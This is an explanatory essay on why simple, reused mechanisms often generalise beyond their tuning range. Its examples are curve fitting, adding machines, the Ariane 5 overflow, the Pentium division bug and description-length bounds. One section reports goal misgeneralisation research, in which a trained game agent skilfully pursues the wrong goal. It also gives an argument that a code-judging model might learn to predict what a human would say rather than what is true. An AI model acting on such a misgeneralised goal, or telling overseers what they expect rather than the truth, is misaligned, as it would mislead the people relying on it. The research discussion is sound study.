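# Why simple mechanisms selected for a narrow task often work beyond the range they were tuned on

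## What does it mean for a mechanism to work beyond its tuning range?

A mechanism generalises when it succeeds on cases that played no part in making it. Engineers, biologists, statisticians and computer scientists all study generalisation, but mostly in different terms, so a few shared definitions help. A *mechanism* is anything that turns inputs into outputs, such as a circuit, a reflex, a program or a trained network. *Selection* is any process that keeps mechanisms because they succeed on some cases, including design and testing, biological evolution, and the training of software. The *tuning range* is the set of cases on which selection judged the mechanism.

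A household thermostat is a product of design. PNNL's *Thermostat controls*, a guide from an American national laboratory, describes it as a device that senses and controls temperature for a heating or cooling system. If its makers test prototypes on the interior walls of ordinary rooms and keep the ones that hold the set temperature, those rooms are the tuning range. The human taste for rich food evolved because seeking out such food helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, so its tuning range is the conditions in which they lived. A program that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs is a product of training, and its tuning range is the labelled photographs its developers trained it on.

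Programs of this last kind are usually neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a neural network as layers of connected processing nodes, where each connection has a strength, or weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, so the network learns the task without anyone writing down the rule. Developers of large models first train them on a huge and varied body of data (pre-training). They may then fine-tune the resulting model by training it further on a narrower set, such as a large collection of radiological images.

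### Three points and three mechanisms

Suppose selection keeps any mechanism that reproduces the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). A lookup table that only stores an answer for each case passes, and so does the line y = 2x. The cubic y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also passes, because one of the brackets, and therefore their product, is zero at each tuning point.

| x | Lookup table | y = 2x | y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) |
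|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.5 | no entry | 5 | 4.625 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | no entry | 8 | 14 |
| 10 | no entry | 20 | 524 |

At x = 4 the lookup table gives no answer, the line gives 8 and the cubic gives 14. The three pairs cannot determine which is right, because all three mechanisms reproduce them perfectly. If the product of brackets in the cubic is multiplied by any number c, the curve still passes through every tuning point but gives 8 + 6c at x = 4, which can be any value, depending on c.

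This freedom does not depend on the particular numbers. Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through any n points. Here that polynomial is the line itself, so the rivals begin only at degree three.

The mechanisms also fail differently. The lookup table avoids wrong answers on new cases only by giving no answer, and a missing entry is easy to notice. The cubic's 14 looks like any other answer, so someone who had checked the curve only at 1, 2 and 3 would have no warning. In *Generalization in vision and motor control*, Poggio and Bizzi distinguish learning from memory by the ability to predict in new situations, which a stored list of examples cannot provide.

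### New cases from the same source, and from elsewhere

A mechanism *generalises within range* when it succeeds on new cases from the same source as its tuning cases. The photo sorter does this when it correctly labels another photograph from the same collection. A mechanism *generalises beyond range* when it succeeds on cases that the tuning source would not have produced. Machine-learning researchers call these "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" generalisation, where a distribution describes how likely a source is to produce each kind of case.

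Within range there is solid theory. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate a result that Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989. Take a class of candidate yes-or-no rules, one of which is correct. Let d stand for the richness of the class, measured as the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way (its VC-dimension). Now draw m examples independently from the source, where

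m ≥ (C · d / ε) · log(1 / (δε))

and C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all the examples will err on at most a fraction ε of further cases from that source. Richer classes need more examples, and so do stricter limits on error.

When there are too few examples, even this modest kind of generalisation fails. Grünwald writes that a high-degree polynomial fitted to a small sample usually matches that sample very well but fits a second sample from the same source poorly. Statisticians call this overfitting. The cubic in the table above is a mild case, because it stays within about 0.4 of the line between 1 and 3. Outside that interval, the gap grows with the cube of x.

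The 1989 guarantee no longer holds once the source changes. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes tuning data that leave out a whole region of the possible cases from data that cover every region but in the wrong proportions. For example, a photo sorter used in a kennel full of puppies might have been trained on no pictures of puppies, or on a set in which only one picture in a thousand showed a puppy.

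Distorted proportions are the easier problem. For every set of cases that makes up at least a fraction ε of the new source, Aaronson and colleagues divide its frequency in the old source by its frequency in the new one. They call the smallest such ratio ρ and prove the same theorem with ερ in place of ε. If every sizeable group of cases in the new source was at least a tenth as common in the old one, the learner needs a little over ten times as many examples. But if the new source contains a sizeable group of cases that never occurred in the old one, ρ is zero and the number of examples given by the formula is infinite. They concede that people mostly care about this situation in practice, and it is also generalisation beyond range in the strict sense.

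A case outside the tuning range can differ from the cases inside it in several ways. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several possibilities for a system that acts in an environment: a new starting state, or a change in what the system observes, how the environment responds, or what earns reward. Sunlight on a thermostat's casing changes how the sensor's reading relates to the room's temperature, whereas a more powerful boiler changes what happens after the switch closes. A thermostat could cope with one of these changes but not the other.

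There can therefore be no general guarantee that a mechanism will work beyond its tuning range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states that low error in training does not by itself guarantee low error on a new distribution. The old and new settings must be related in some way, and anyone who predicts success is assuming such a relation, whether or not they state it.

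### What the mechanism does, and whether that is still right

Asking whether a mechanism "works" outside its tuning range raises two questions, what it will do there and whether that still serves the purpose it was selected for. People often treat these as one question. We can learn what the mechanism does by running it or examining its parts, but to judge whether that serves the purpose, we also need to know what the purpose was and the relevant facts about the world.

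A mechanism can operate exactly as before outside its tuning range and still fail at its task. A thermostat in direct sunlight still responds to the temperature at its sensor, but Save on Energy's *The best thermostat placement for energy efficiency*, a Canadian guide for householders, warns that sunlight or a nearby air vent can cause false readings and run the heating or cooling unnecessarily. Similarly, the line y = 2x always gives 8 at x = 4. If that line fits the prices of one, two and three apples, it also gives the right price for four, unless the shop offers a discount, such as four for 7.

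An experiment with a simple video game separates the two questions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which stood at the far right end of every training level. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the trained player still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

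The player kept its skill but used it to pursue the wrong goal, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. Falling into pits would have been a failure of capability. They argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a capable system with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while incompetence leads only to accidents. Their argument concerns more powerful systems; the game shows only that one failure can occur without the other. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants.

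Sometimes it is unclear whether anything went wrong. In another of their experiments, the player learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and found that it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was an error depends on whether the trainers wanted lines or yellow things. Nothing in the training levels distinguished the two, so the player could not have learned the difference from the reward.

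Better labels would not remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system trained to judge whether computer code is correct, with labels that are never wrong. The system might learn to predict which code is correct, or it might learn to predict what a human engineer would say about the code. Both policies are optimal on the training examples, but they give different answers on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to find. A developer who wanted the truth about such code could not tell from the training results which policy the system had learned.

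### Simplicity, and the puzzle

Most people shown the three pairs would continue with 8 and say they chose it because the line is simpler. *Description length* measures simplicity as the number of bits needed to write a mechanism down in a stated language (a rule that is short in one language may be long in another). A short description is possible only where there is some regularity. Grünwald illustrates this with strings of 10,000 binary digits. A one-line program can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times, but if the string comes from tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it.

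Measurements can be described more briefly in the same way. Grünwald uses a table of the heights from which an object was dropped and the time each fall took. One can write out every measured time in full, or write down the heights, the few coefficients of the law of falling bodies, and the small differences between the predicted and measured times. The version with the law is much shorter for all but very small tables.

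By this measure, the line needs one number, 2, while the cubic, which multiplies out to x³ − 6x² + 13x − 6, needs four. The lookup table is hardly longer than the cubic when it holds three pairs, but it grows with every added case, while the line stays the same length. Statisticians often use a rougher measure, the number of adjustable parameters in a model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* explains. The line is simpler than the cubic by that measure too.

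It is much harder to explain why being short should make a mechanism accurate. Sober (2026), in *Ockham’s Razor*, observes that people find simple theories easy to understand and beautiful, but that neither fact bears on whether a theory is true. He recalls David Hume's argument that all inference from experience presupposes that the future will resemble the past. Hume found no rational justification for this principle and attributed our reliance on it to habit. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, asks how a fixed bias toward simplicity could help anyone find truths that may be complex. He surveys the textbook answers and judges them all "wishful, circular, or irrelevant".

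Yet mechanisms often work beyond their tuning range. Aaronson and colleagues imagine that the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph of a cat or dog, and that a new photograph has a yellow one. A network might have learned to tell cats from dogs, or it might have learned to do so but swap the answers whenever that pixel is not red. Both rules fit the training photographs equally well and are almost equally easy for a network to represent, and the theory of the 1980s gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Still, nobody seriously expects one yellow pixel to make a working classifier swap its answers.

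A player trained on the coin game can also succeed beyond its tuning range. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same failure when the experiment was repeated, then describes a variation in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. The player trained on those levels collected coins from any part of a level, including the four-fifths where it had never encountered one.

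Infinitely many curves pass through the three tuning points, but almost none of them give 8 at x = 4. If cases outside the range did not affect which mechanism was selected, why would mechanisms often succeed on them, and why would short mechanisms succeed more often?

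## Why can an adding machine do sums nobody tested when a table cannot?

An adding machine can do long sums that nobody tested because long sums consist of the same small steps as short ones. When you add 47 and 85 on paper, the units column gives 7 + 5 = 12, so you write 2 and carry 1. The tens column, with the carried 1, gives 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so you write 3 and carry 1. The last carry becomes the hundreds digit, making 132.

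In every column, two digits and a carry go in, and one digit and a carry come out. The carry is always 0 or 1, because even 9 + 9 + 1 is only 19, so a list of 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 facts covers every possible column. A machine that holds these facts, works from right to left and passes each carry to the next column can add numbers of any length, as long as it does not run out of columns.

A table of finished sums needs a separate entry for every pair of numbers. There are 100 numbers from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 pairs, and each extra digit multiplies the number of pairs by 100.

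| Length of the numbers | Entries in a table of sums | Column facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 100 | 200 |
| 2 digits | 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 digits | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| 10 digits | 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 | 200 |

For single-digit sums, the table is shorter than column addition, because no carry comes in and half of the column facts go unused. From two digits onwards, column addition is far shorter, and it stays the same length as the numbers get longer, while the table grows.

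### Why two-digit tests are enough

Suppose testers try the machine on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The units column never receives a carry, so it uses only 100 of the 200 facts. The tens column uses all 200, since testers can send a carry into any pair of tens digits with units digits that add up to ten or more. Each fact with an incoming carry comes up in 45 of the 10,000 sums, and each fact without one comes up more often. Testers could use every fact at least once with just 128 well-chosen sums.

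If the machine passes all 10,000 tests, every column fact is correct, because a wrong digit would appear in the answer and a wrong carry would spoil the next digit. If the machine then adds two 50-digit numbers, the units column uses a correct fact, so it produces the correct digit and carry. The tens column therefore starts from the correct carry and also uses a correct fact, and the same holds for each column after it. The machine gets the whole sum right, although nobody tested it on numbers longer than two digits.

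A table of the 10,000 sums passes the same tests but has no entry for 123 + 456. So to predict that the adding machine will add longer numbers correctly, the testers also need to know how it works, and in particular that every column uses the same addition facts. A machine that adds in the first two columns and subtracts in the third would also pass all 10,000 tests, because in those tests the third column only ever contains a carry. Testers who could not look inside would have to rely on general arguments about short rules, which are weaker than an argument from how the machine works.

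The tests must also use every addition fact. A machine tested only on single-digit sums has never used a fact with an incoming carry, so it could have all 100 of those wrong. It would then fail on 27 + 35 despite passing every test.

### The full adder, and where it stops

Computers add in the same way, but with only the digits 0 and 1. Engineers call the circuit for one column a full adder. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, describes it as having three inputs and two outputs, sum and carry, which together give the number of 1s among the inputs as a two-digit binary number. The three inputs have only eight possible combinations, so a short table can list everything the circuit does.

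| First digit | Second digit | Carry in | Sum | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even this table has a shorter description. In *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, Edelman (1997) writes the sum as a + b + c modulo 2, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. The carry is 1 when at least two inputs are 1.

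A chain of 64 full adders can add any of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of numbers. Nobody could test them all, but an engineer can check the eight rows of a full adder's truth table and the wiring between the columns. A real chip has a separate copy of the circuit for each column, so the engineer also has to test every copy, because a defect in the fortieth would not affect small sums.

A chain of eight full adders handles numbers from 0 to 255. In binary, 200 is 11001000 and 100 is 01100100. Their sum, 300, is 100101100, which has nine digits. The chain has nowhere to put the ninth digit, which is worth 256, so it returns 00101100, or 44, an error engineers call overflow.

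An 8-bit adder passes all 10,000 two-digit tests, since the largest of those sums is 99 + 99 = 198, but it returns 44 for 200 + 100. Every full adder in the chain follows its table correctly, but this sum needs a ninth column and the machine has only eight. The argument about 50-digit numbers assumed that there was always another column.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence, the European launcher Ariane 5 veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that engineers had carried over from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. On Ariane 5, the software failed because a number was too large for the space set aside to store it.

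The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One part aligned the sensors before launch, on the assumption that the rocket was standing still. This part calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. During the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight, the value could not reach that limit. Ariane 5 flew a different path and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds into the sequence, the value no longer fitted and the conversion failed.

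Unlike the 8-bit adder, which overflows without warning, this conversion raised an error, and the specification required the computer to shut down after any error. Shutting down is reasonable after a random hardware fault, because a second unit was running as a backup. But the backup ran identical software on the same flight, and it had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

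The calculation that failed was part of alignment, which matters only before lift-off. The Ariane 4 software kept alignment running for about 40 seconds afterwards so that crews could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need this feature. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board presumes that the engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

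The engineers found seven variables that could cause an overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they believed, correctly for Ariane 4, that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Testers subjected the unit to harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 would produce but never ran it through an Ariane 5 flight path. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault.

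Years of successful Ariane 4 flights provided evidence only about the velocities that Ariane 4 reached. Engineers could have discovered the problem without flying Ariane 5, because the limit of a 16-bit integer was visible in the code and they could calculate the planned velocity. The Board argued that every mission-critical device should come with a statement of its operating limits, which someone could have compared with the new trajectory. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to switch off alignment after lift-off, stop the processor from shutting down when it detected a fault, and test the electronics with simulations of real trajectories.

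### The Pentium's division table

Reusing a small set of facts makes a mechanism general, but it also carries any error in them into many results. Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, had a fast division circuit that relied on a table with a few wrong entries.

The circuit uses a form of long division called SRT, after its inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher. In ordinary long division, each digit of the answer must be right before the next step. SRT allows negative digits, so a later digit can correct one that was slightly too large. For example, to divide 87 by 3, one could choose 3 as the first digit instead of 2. That gives 30 × 3 = 90, which is 3 too much, so the next digit is −1 and the answer is 30 − 1 = 29.

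Because a digit only has to be close, the circuit can look it up from rough values. The Pentium works in base 4 with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Let d be the divisor and p the remainder at some step. The table supplies a digit q, and the circuit computes the next remainder as

4 × (p − q × d)

Edelman shows that every remainder must stay between −8/3 and 8/3 times the divisor. Even an endless run of 2s adds up to only 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3, so later digits cannot make up for a larger remainder. He calls it a popular misconception that SRT can recover from any mistake. It tolerates only a choice between two neighbouring digits that are both valid.

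Ken Shirriff's *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) describes how the division circuit uses seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor to select one of 2,048 cells in a table. A table this small is enough to divide 64-bit numbers because the circuit uses it again at every step. Intel filled the unused cells outside the permitted range of remainders with 0, but it drew the range's upper boundary in the wrong place. By Shirriff's count, 16 cells therefore held 0 instead of 2. The circuit can reach only five of them, so the other eleven have no effect.

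Pratt traces a limiting case, with a divisor of 9/8 and a remainder of 3. The circuit should subtract 2 × 9/8 and multiply the result, 3/4, by 4, which gives 3 again. If the table supplies 0 instead of 2, the circuit subtracts nothing and gets 12. The register can only hold values from −8 up to 8, so 12 overflows to −4. This is below the range the table was meant to cover, so the circuit again subtracts nothing. The next multiplication gives −16, which overflows to 0. The remainder is lost, and the answer is missing the digits that should have accounted for it.

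Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, made the error public in October 1994 after his Pentium returned a wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441 and an older processor did not. Tim Coe, an engineer who designed similar hardware, then worked out how the circuit operated from its wrong answers alone and found a much larger error. Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, gives both results of Coe's division:

| 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 | Result |
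|---|---|
| Correct | 1.333820449… |
| Flawed Pentium | 1.333739068… |

Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, multiplying the quotient by 3,145,727, and subtracting the product from 4,195,835 should leave 0, but on a flawed Pentium it leaves 256. Intel eventually agreed to replace the chips and recorded a charge of $475 million.

### Why the tests missed it

A test of short cases checks a reusable part only if those cases use it. Five of the 2,048 cells were bad, but Pratt puts the error rate at one in 9 billion random divisions at the precision most programs use. Edelman explains that the circuit can reach a bad cell only from the cell immediately below it, and only if the divisor has six 1s in a row at certain positions. Even then, the first eight digits are always correct. By comparison, the rarest column fact in the two-digit addition tests appears in 45 of every 10,000 sums.

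Testing missed the fault only partly because it was rare. Pratt points out that engineers will not write a test for a cell they believe no input can reach, so tests designed to exercise every part of the table would leave out the very cells the designers were wrong about. Random inputs do not depend on the designers' beliefs. Pratt estimates that a Pentium doing nothing but random divisions would err about once every 75 minutes, so a day of such divisions, checked against a correct processor, would probably have revealed the fault. He also warns that checking a proof by hand can create false confidence and make a computer-checked proof seem unnecessary.

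The cause of the wrong cells is still disputed. Intel blamed a script that failed to copy some entries into the circuit. Shirriff doubts this because the missing cells exactly follow a mathematical boundary, as they would if someone had miscalculated it. The circuit rounds remainders down before looking them up, so the designers had to lower some of the table's boundaries by 1/8 to compensate. They should have left the top boundary where it was, but the faulty table follows the lowered line. Pratt had suspected the same mistake in 1995. Neither had access to Intel's records, but a calculation error explains the pattern of missing cells better than a copying error does.

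Intel's repair is more surprising. Newspapers reported at the time that the company had added transistors to supply the missing entries. Shirriff examined a faulty chip and a corrected one under a microscope and found that Intel had removed hundreds of transistors. It had filled all the unused cells with 2, including the five that caused errors. (The table does not store signs, so the same 2 also serves for −2.)

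Filling the unused cells with 2s made the circuit smaller because the Pentium stores its table as patterns rather than cell by cell. Each row of the circuit describes one pattern, which can fill a large rectangular block of cells. Jagged boundaries need many more rows. The original table had a jagged edge between the 2s and the unused 0s, and it took 112 rows. Removing that edge reduced the number to 74.

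The shorter table was also correct in cells that the designers had wrongly treated as irrelevant, partly because the digit needed at each step rises with the ratio of remainder to divisor, so 2 is the natural value to continue with above the region of 2s. In this case, the regularity that made the table shorter was also the one the division required. The 0s that Intel used there were arbitrary filler, which Pratt guesses it chose to save power.

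### Arithmetic built from stored facts

In *Artificial Addition* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagined a world where people can add sheep by instinct but nobody knows the rule for addition. Their calculators contain a giant table of sums for numbers between zero and one hundred, which experts typed in by hand. If someone enters two hundred plus two hundred, the calculator displays "Error: Outrange".

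The researchers in the story propose various remedies, but none of them tries to find out what addition is. Some want to store more facts, or build a machine that can collect them from the Web. Others want to imitate evolution, scan a human brain, train neural networks, or wait until computers have as much processing power as the brain.

Yudkowsky concludes that it is dangerous to accept statements one could not work out again from one's own knowledge, as the calculators do when they play back sums that people supplied. He also warns against looking for clever ways around a basic confusion instead of resolving it. Real computers can add large numbers, he notes, because they store each number as an ordered structure of 32 bits. The imaginary calculators treat "thirty-seven" as a label with no parts, so there are no columns and nothing for a machine to reuse. The 200 column facts depend on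 writing numbers as digits.

The parable explains well why a table of sums cannot go beyond its entries, but it is less convincing as a forecast about research. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), a reply by an admirer of the essay, concedes that the essay has not aged well and quotes its proposals to keep storing or learning facts, which Yudkowsky had presented as confused. Developers have since trained neural networks that add, although a correct answer does not reveal whether a network has learned the rule. The parable does not rule out that a learning process given a list of sums could find something shorter that reproduces it.

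### Tasks with no rule

For some tasks, no rule is shorter than a table of the answers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, used 1,500 real athletes to examine how a language model (a network trained to predict text) recalls which sport an athlete plays. Knowing the sports of the first 1,499 helps little with the last, because names mostly have no connection with sports.

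The team calls a task pure memorisation if known examples help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is. Knowing LeBron James's basketball team, for instance, does not tell anyone Donovan Mitchell's. The task has no equivalent of an adding machine's columns, because cases share no parts that affect the answer. A list of such facts resembles the record of coin tosses that no short program can print. The simplest mechanism available is therefore a lookup table, which needs a new entry for each new athlete.

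This also limits what anyone can learn by looking inside the network. The researchers traced the sports lookup to five layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not fully explain how those layers produced the answers. They argue that this is unsurprising. An adding machine has intermediate results with a clear meaning, such as the carry from the units column. In pure memorisation, the intermediate results that determine the answer can only be combinations of facts about individual cases, so the most complete explanation may be the table itself.

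Few real tasks are pure memorisation. Google DeepMind's team found that even the last part of an athlete's name helps a little in predicting the sport. The team describes many tasks as memorisation with rules of thumb, such as forming English plurals. Adding "s" works for most nouns, but a speaker has to memorise "children". The rule gives a good guess for a noun missing from the list of exceptions, but for an athlete missing from the table, it is hard to do much better than name the most common sport.

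## Does the simplest rule that fits the cases have to hold elsewhere?

The simplest rule that fits the cases does not have to hold elsewhere, but there are good reasons to expect that it often will. A theorem from the 1980s guarantees that a short rule which fits enough random cases will make few errors on further cases from the same source. For cases from elsewhere, there is only a looser argument, which is that a rule that changes at the edge of the tested range usually takes more bits to write down than one that stays the same. The strength of this argument depends on the language used to measure the rule's length and on what the world is like.

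### How a rule's length limits its errors

In *Occam's razor* (1987), Blumer and colleagues showed that any efficient method of finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the observations is also a method of learning to predict. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* gives a brief proof.

Suppose a rule gets 7% of the cases from some source wrong. Its chance of getting one random case right is 93%, and its chance of getting 100 independent random cases right is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10,000. In general, a rule with error rate ε passes m independent tests with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).

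Fitting the cases would be enough evidence for a rule if someone had picked it before seeing them. But selection picks a rule because it fits, and if we test enough bad rules, some will fit by luck. We can correct for this by setting a stricter standard for long rules, because there are so many of them. We write every rule as a string of bits in a prefix-free code, where no complete description is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10 and 11 form such a code. We give each string of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so these three weigh 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In any prefix-free code, the weights add up to at most 1.

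Now choose a small probability δ, and call a rule of L bits bad if its error rate is higher than

ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

Putting this ε into e^(−εm) gives δ × 2^(−L), so a bad rule of L bits has at most that probability of passing all m tests. The probability that at least one bad rule passes is no greater than the sum of these probabilities over all the bad rules, which is at most δ because the weights 2^(−L) add up to at most 1. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all m cases has an error rate no higher than the formula allows for its length. Any prefix-free language will do, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes, but one must fix it before seeing the cases.

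Column addition uses 200 facts, each with four bits for the digit and one for the carry, for a total of 1,000 bits. A table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 needs eight bits per entry, or 80,000 bits. Both figures leave out the instructions for using the facts. Suppose a mechanism fits 10,000 sums drawn at random from that range, and let δ be 0.01.

| Length of the rule in bits | Highest error rate the formula allows |
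|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 (column facts) | 7.0% |
| 14,400 | 99.9% |
| 80,000 (table of sums) | 555% |

No error rate can exceed 100%, so the last figure is uninformative, but a rule that fits every draw can still fail often on new ones. Ten thousand random draws from 10,000 possible sums include many repeats and miss about 3,700 of the sums on average. A table that stores the answers to the sums that came up, and has 0 everywhere else, fits every draw but is wrong on about 37% of further draws. A fully correct table has the same length, so we can't tell the two apart by length.

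When a rule makes some mistakes on the tested cases, the guarantee is weaker. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new cases exceeds the rate on the tested ones by at most √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)), where L is the rule's length in bits and m is the number of tested cases. For a 1,000-bit rule and 10,000 cases, that is about 19 percentage points.

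There is also a partial result in the other direction, which *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) credits to Board and Pitt. It covers classes of rules in which a rule with a list of exceptions attached is still a member. If such a class is learnable at all, a method that looks for short consistent rules can learn it.

All of this concerns new cases from the same source. The machine that adds in two columns and subtracts in the third satisfies the bound but still gets 123 + 456 wrong. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization*, Sterkenburg (2026) points out that the assumption of independent draws from one unchanging source already serves the same role as Hume's principle that the future will resemble the past.

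### Few rules, not necessarily simple ones

The proof depends only on there being few short rules, not on their being simple. The statistician Cosma Shalizi illustrates this in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) by numbering all possible rules in some order and keeping only those whose number has the form p to the power of (p to the power of p), where p is a prime no larger than the number of cases. The list is short, but most of the rules on it are enormous programs, since the number for p = 5 already has 2,185 digits.

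With 10,000 cases, the list contains 1,229 rules. If one of them fits every case, its error rate is at most about 0.12% with 99% confidence, a far better guarantee than the one for column addition. In a language designed around this list, an 11-bit label could identify any rule on it, and the formula would again give about 0.12%.

None of the rules on Shalizi's list is likely to fit. We can use the bound to draw a conclusion if a rule from a small set, chosen in advance, matches 10,000 observations, but the bound gives no reason to expect a match. Column addition does match, and this depends on how sums work as well as on which rules we were willing to consider.

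Sterkenburg (2023) argues in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that the kind of simplicity learning theory justifies belongs to a whole class of rules. A class is simple when its rules can match few of the possible patterns of answers. Whether or not the truth is simple, the class must be simple to guarantee finding a rule nearly as good as the best one in it. But even the best rule in the class may be poor.

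The number of adjustable parameters can be a misleading measure of how simple a class of rules is. Sterkenburg (2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter, α. With suitable choices of α, these curves can separate sets of points of any size into two groups in every possible way, so the class is as rich as a class can be. A class containing only a few very complicated polynomials is simple by comparison.

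### The price of an exception

We need to compare rules that agree on every tested case before we can say anything about untested ones. The philosopher Saul Kripke described one such pair in 1982. He imagined someone who had never added numbers as large as 57, and he defined an operation, "quus", that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. So 68 plus 57 is 125, but 68 quus 57 is 5. The two operations agree on all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers below 57.

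A programmer who already has a routine for addition could write quus as "if both numbers are below 57, add them; otherwise answer 5". This program still uses the whole addition routine, and it also needs a test, a boundary and an instruction for numbers past the boundary, each of which adds bits to the program. The same is true of any rule that follows addition up to some point and then does something else.

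Addition is shorter than each such rule, but there are infinitely many of them, one for every boundary and every alternative, so we have to compare its weight with their combined weight. Suppose the "if", the "otherwise" and the comparison add 20 bits to the code for addition, and the boundary and the alternative are written in a prefix-free code. The weights of all possible choices of boundary and alternative then add up to at most 1, so all these rules together weigh at most 2^(−20) times as much as plain addition, which is less than a millionth.

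A process that keeps the shortest rule that fits the cases will choose addition over all the quus-like rules. A process that picks rules at random in proportion to their weight will almost always choose addition too. A process that ignores length does not favor addition, and the quus-like rules vastly outnumber it. The argument therefore holds only to the extent that the selection process favors short rules.

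If selection weights rules by 2^(−L), an extra clause of 20 bits makes a rule about a million times less likely, however long the rest of its description is. This applies to the earlier photo classifier that might swap its answers whenever the top-left pixel is not red. A clause about one pixel adds so little to a network described in millions of bits that the two versions seem almost equally simple, but the swapping version is still about a million times less likely.

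A mechanism's behaviour can change at a boundary without an extra rule specifying the change. No engineer had to write a clause to make an 8-bit adder overflow, or to make the Ariane 5 software fail above 32,767. Real mechanisms have finite memory, finite strength and sensors with a limited span, and these limits can create such boundaries.

Kripke's own question was what fact about a person's past makes it true that they meant plus and not quus. He thought simplicity couldn't answer it, because it can only help us choose between hypotheses once we know what they are hypotheses about. Someone choosing between two adding machines has an easier problem, since the machines differ inside and will give different answers when given 68 and 57.

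### Prediction when the source may change

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of description length, turned the preference for short rules into a complete method of prediction. Suppose binary digits arrive one at a time, and we want to guess the next. The method starts with every program that could produce a sequence of digits and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L). It discards a program as soon as one of its digits is wrong. To predict the next digit, it compares the total weight of the surviving programs that give 0 with the total weight of those that give 1.

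If some program of K bits produces the true sequence, this method makes at most K mistakes, no matter how long the sequence runs. The total weight starts at no more than 1. Each time the method makes a mistake, programs with at least half of the remaining weight have predicted the wrong digit and are dropped, so after n mistakes at most 2^(−n) is left. The true program is never dropped and has weight 2^(−K), so n is at most K. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, the method therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, whether it predicts a million digits or a billion.

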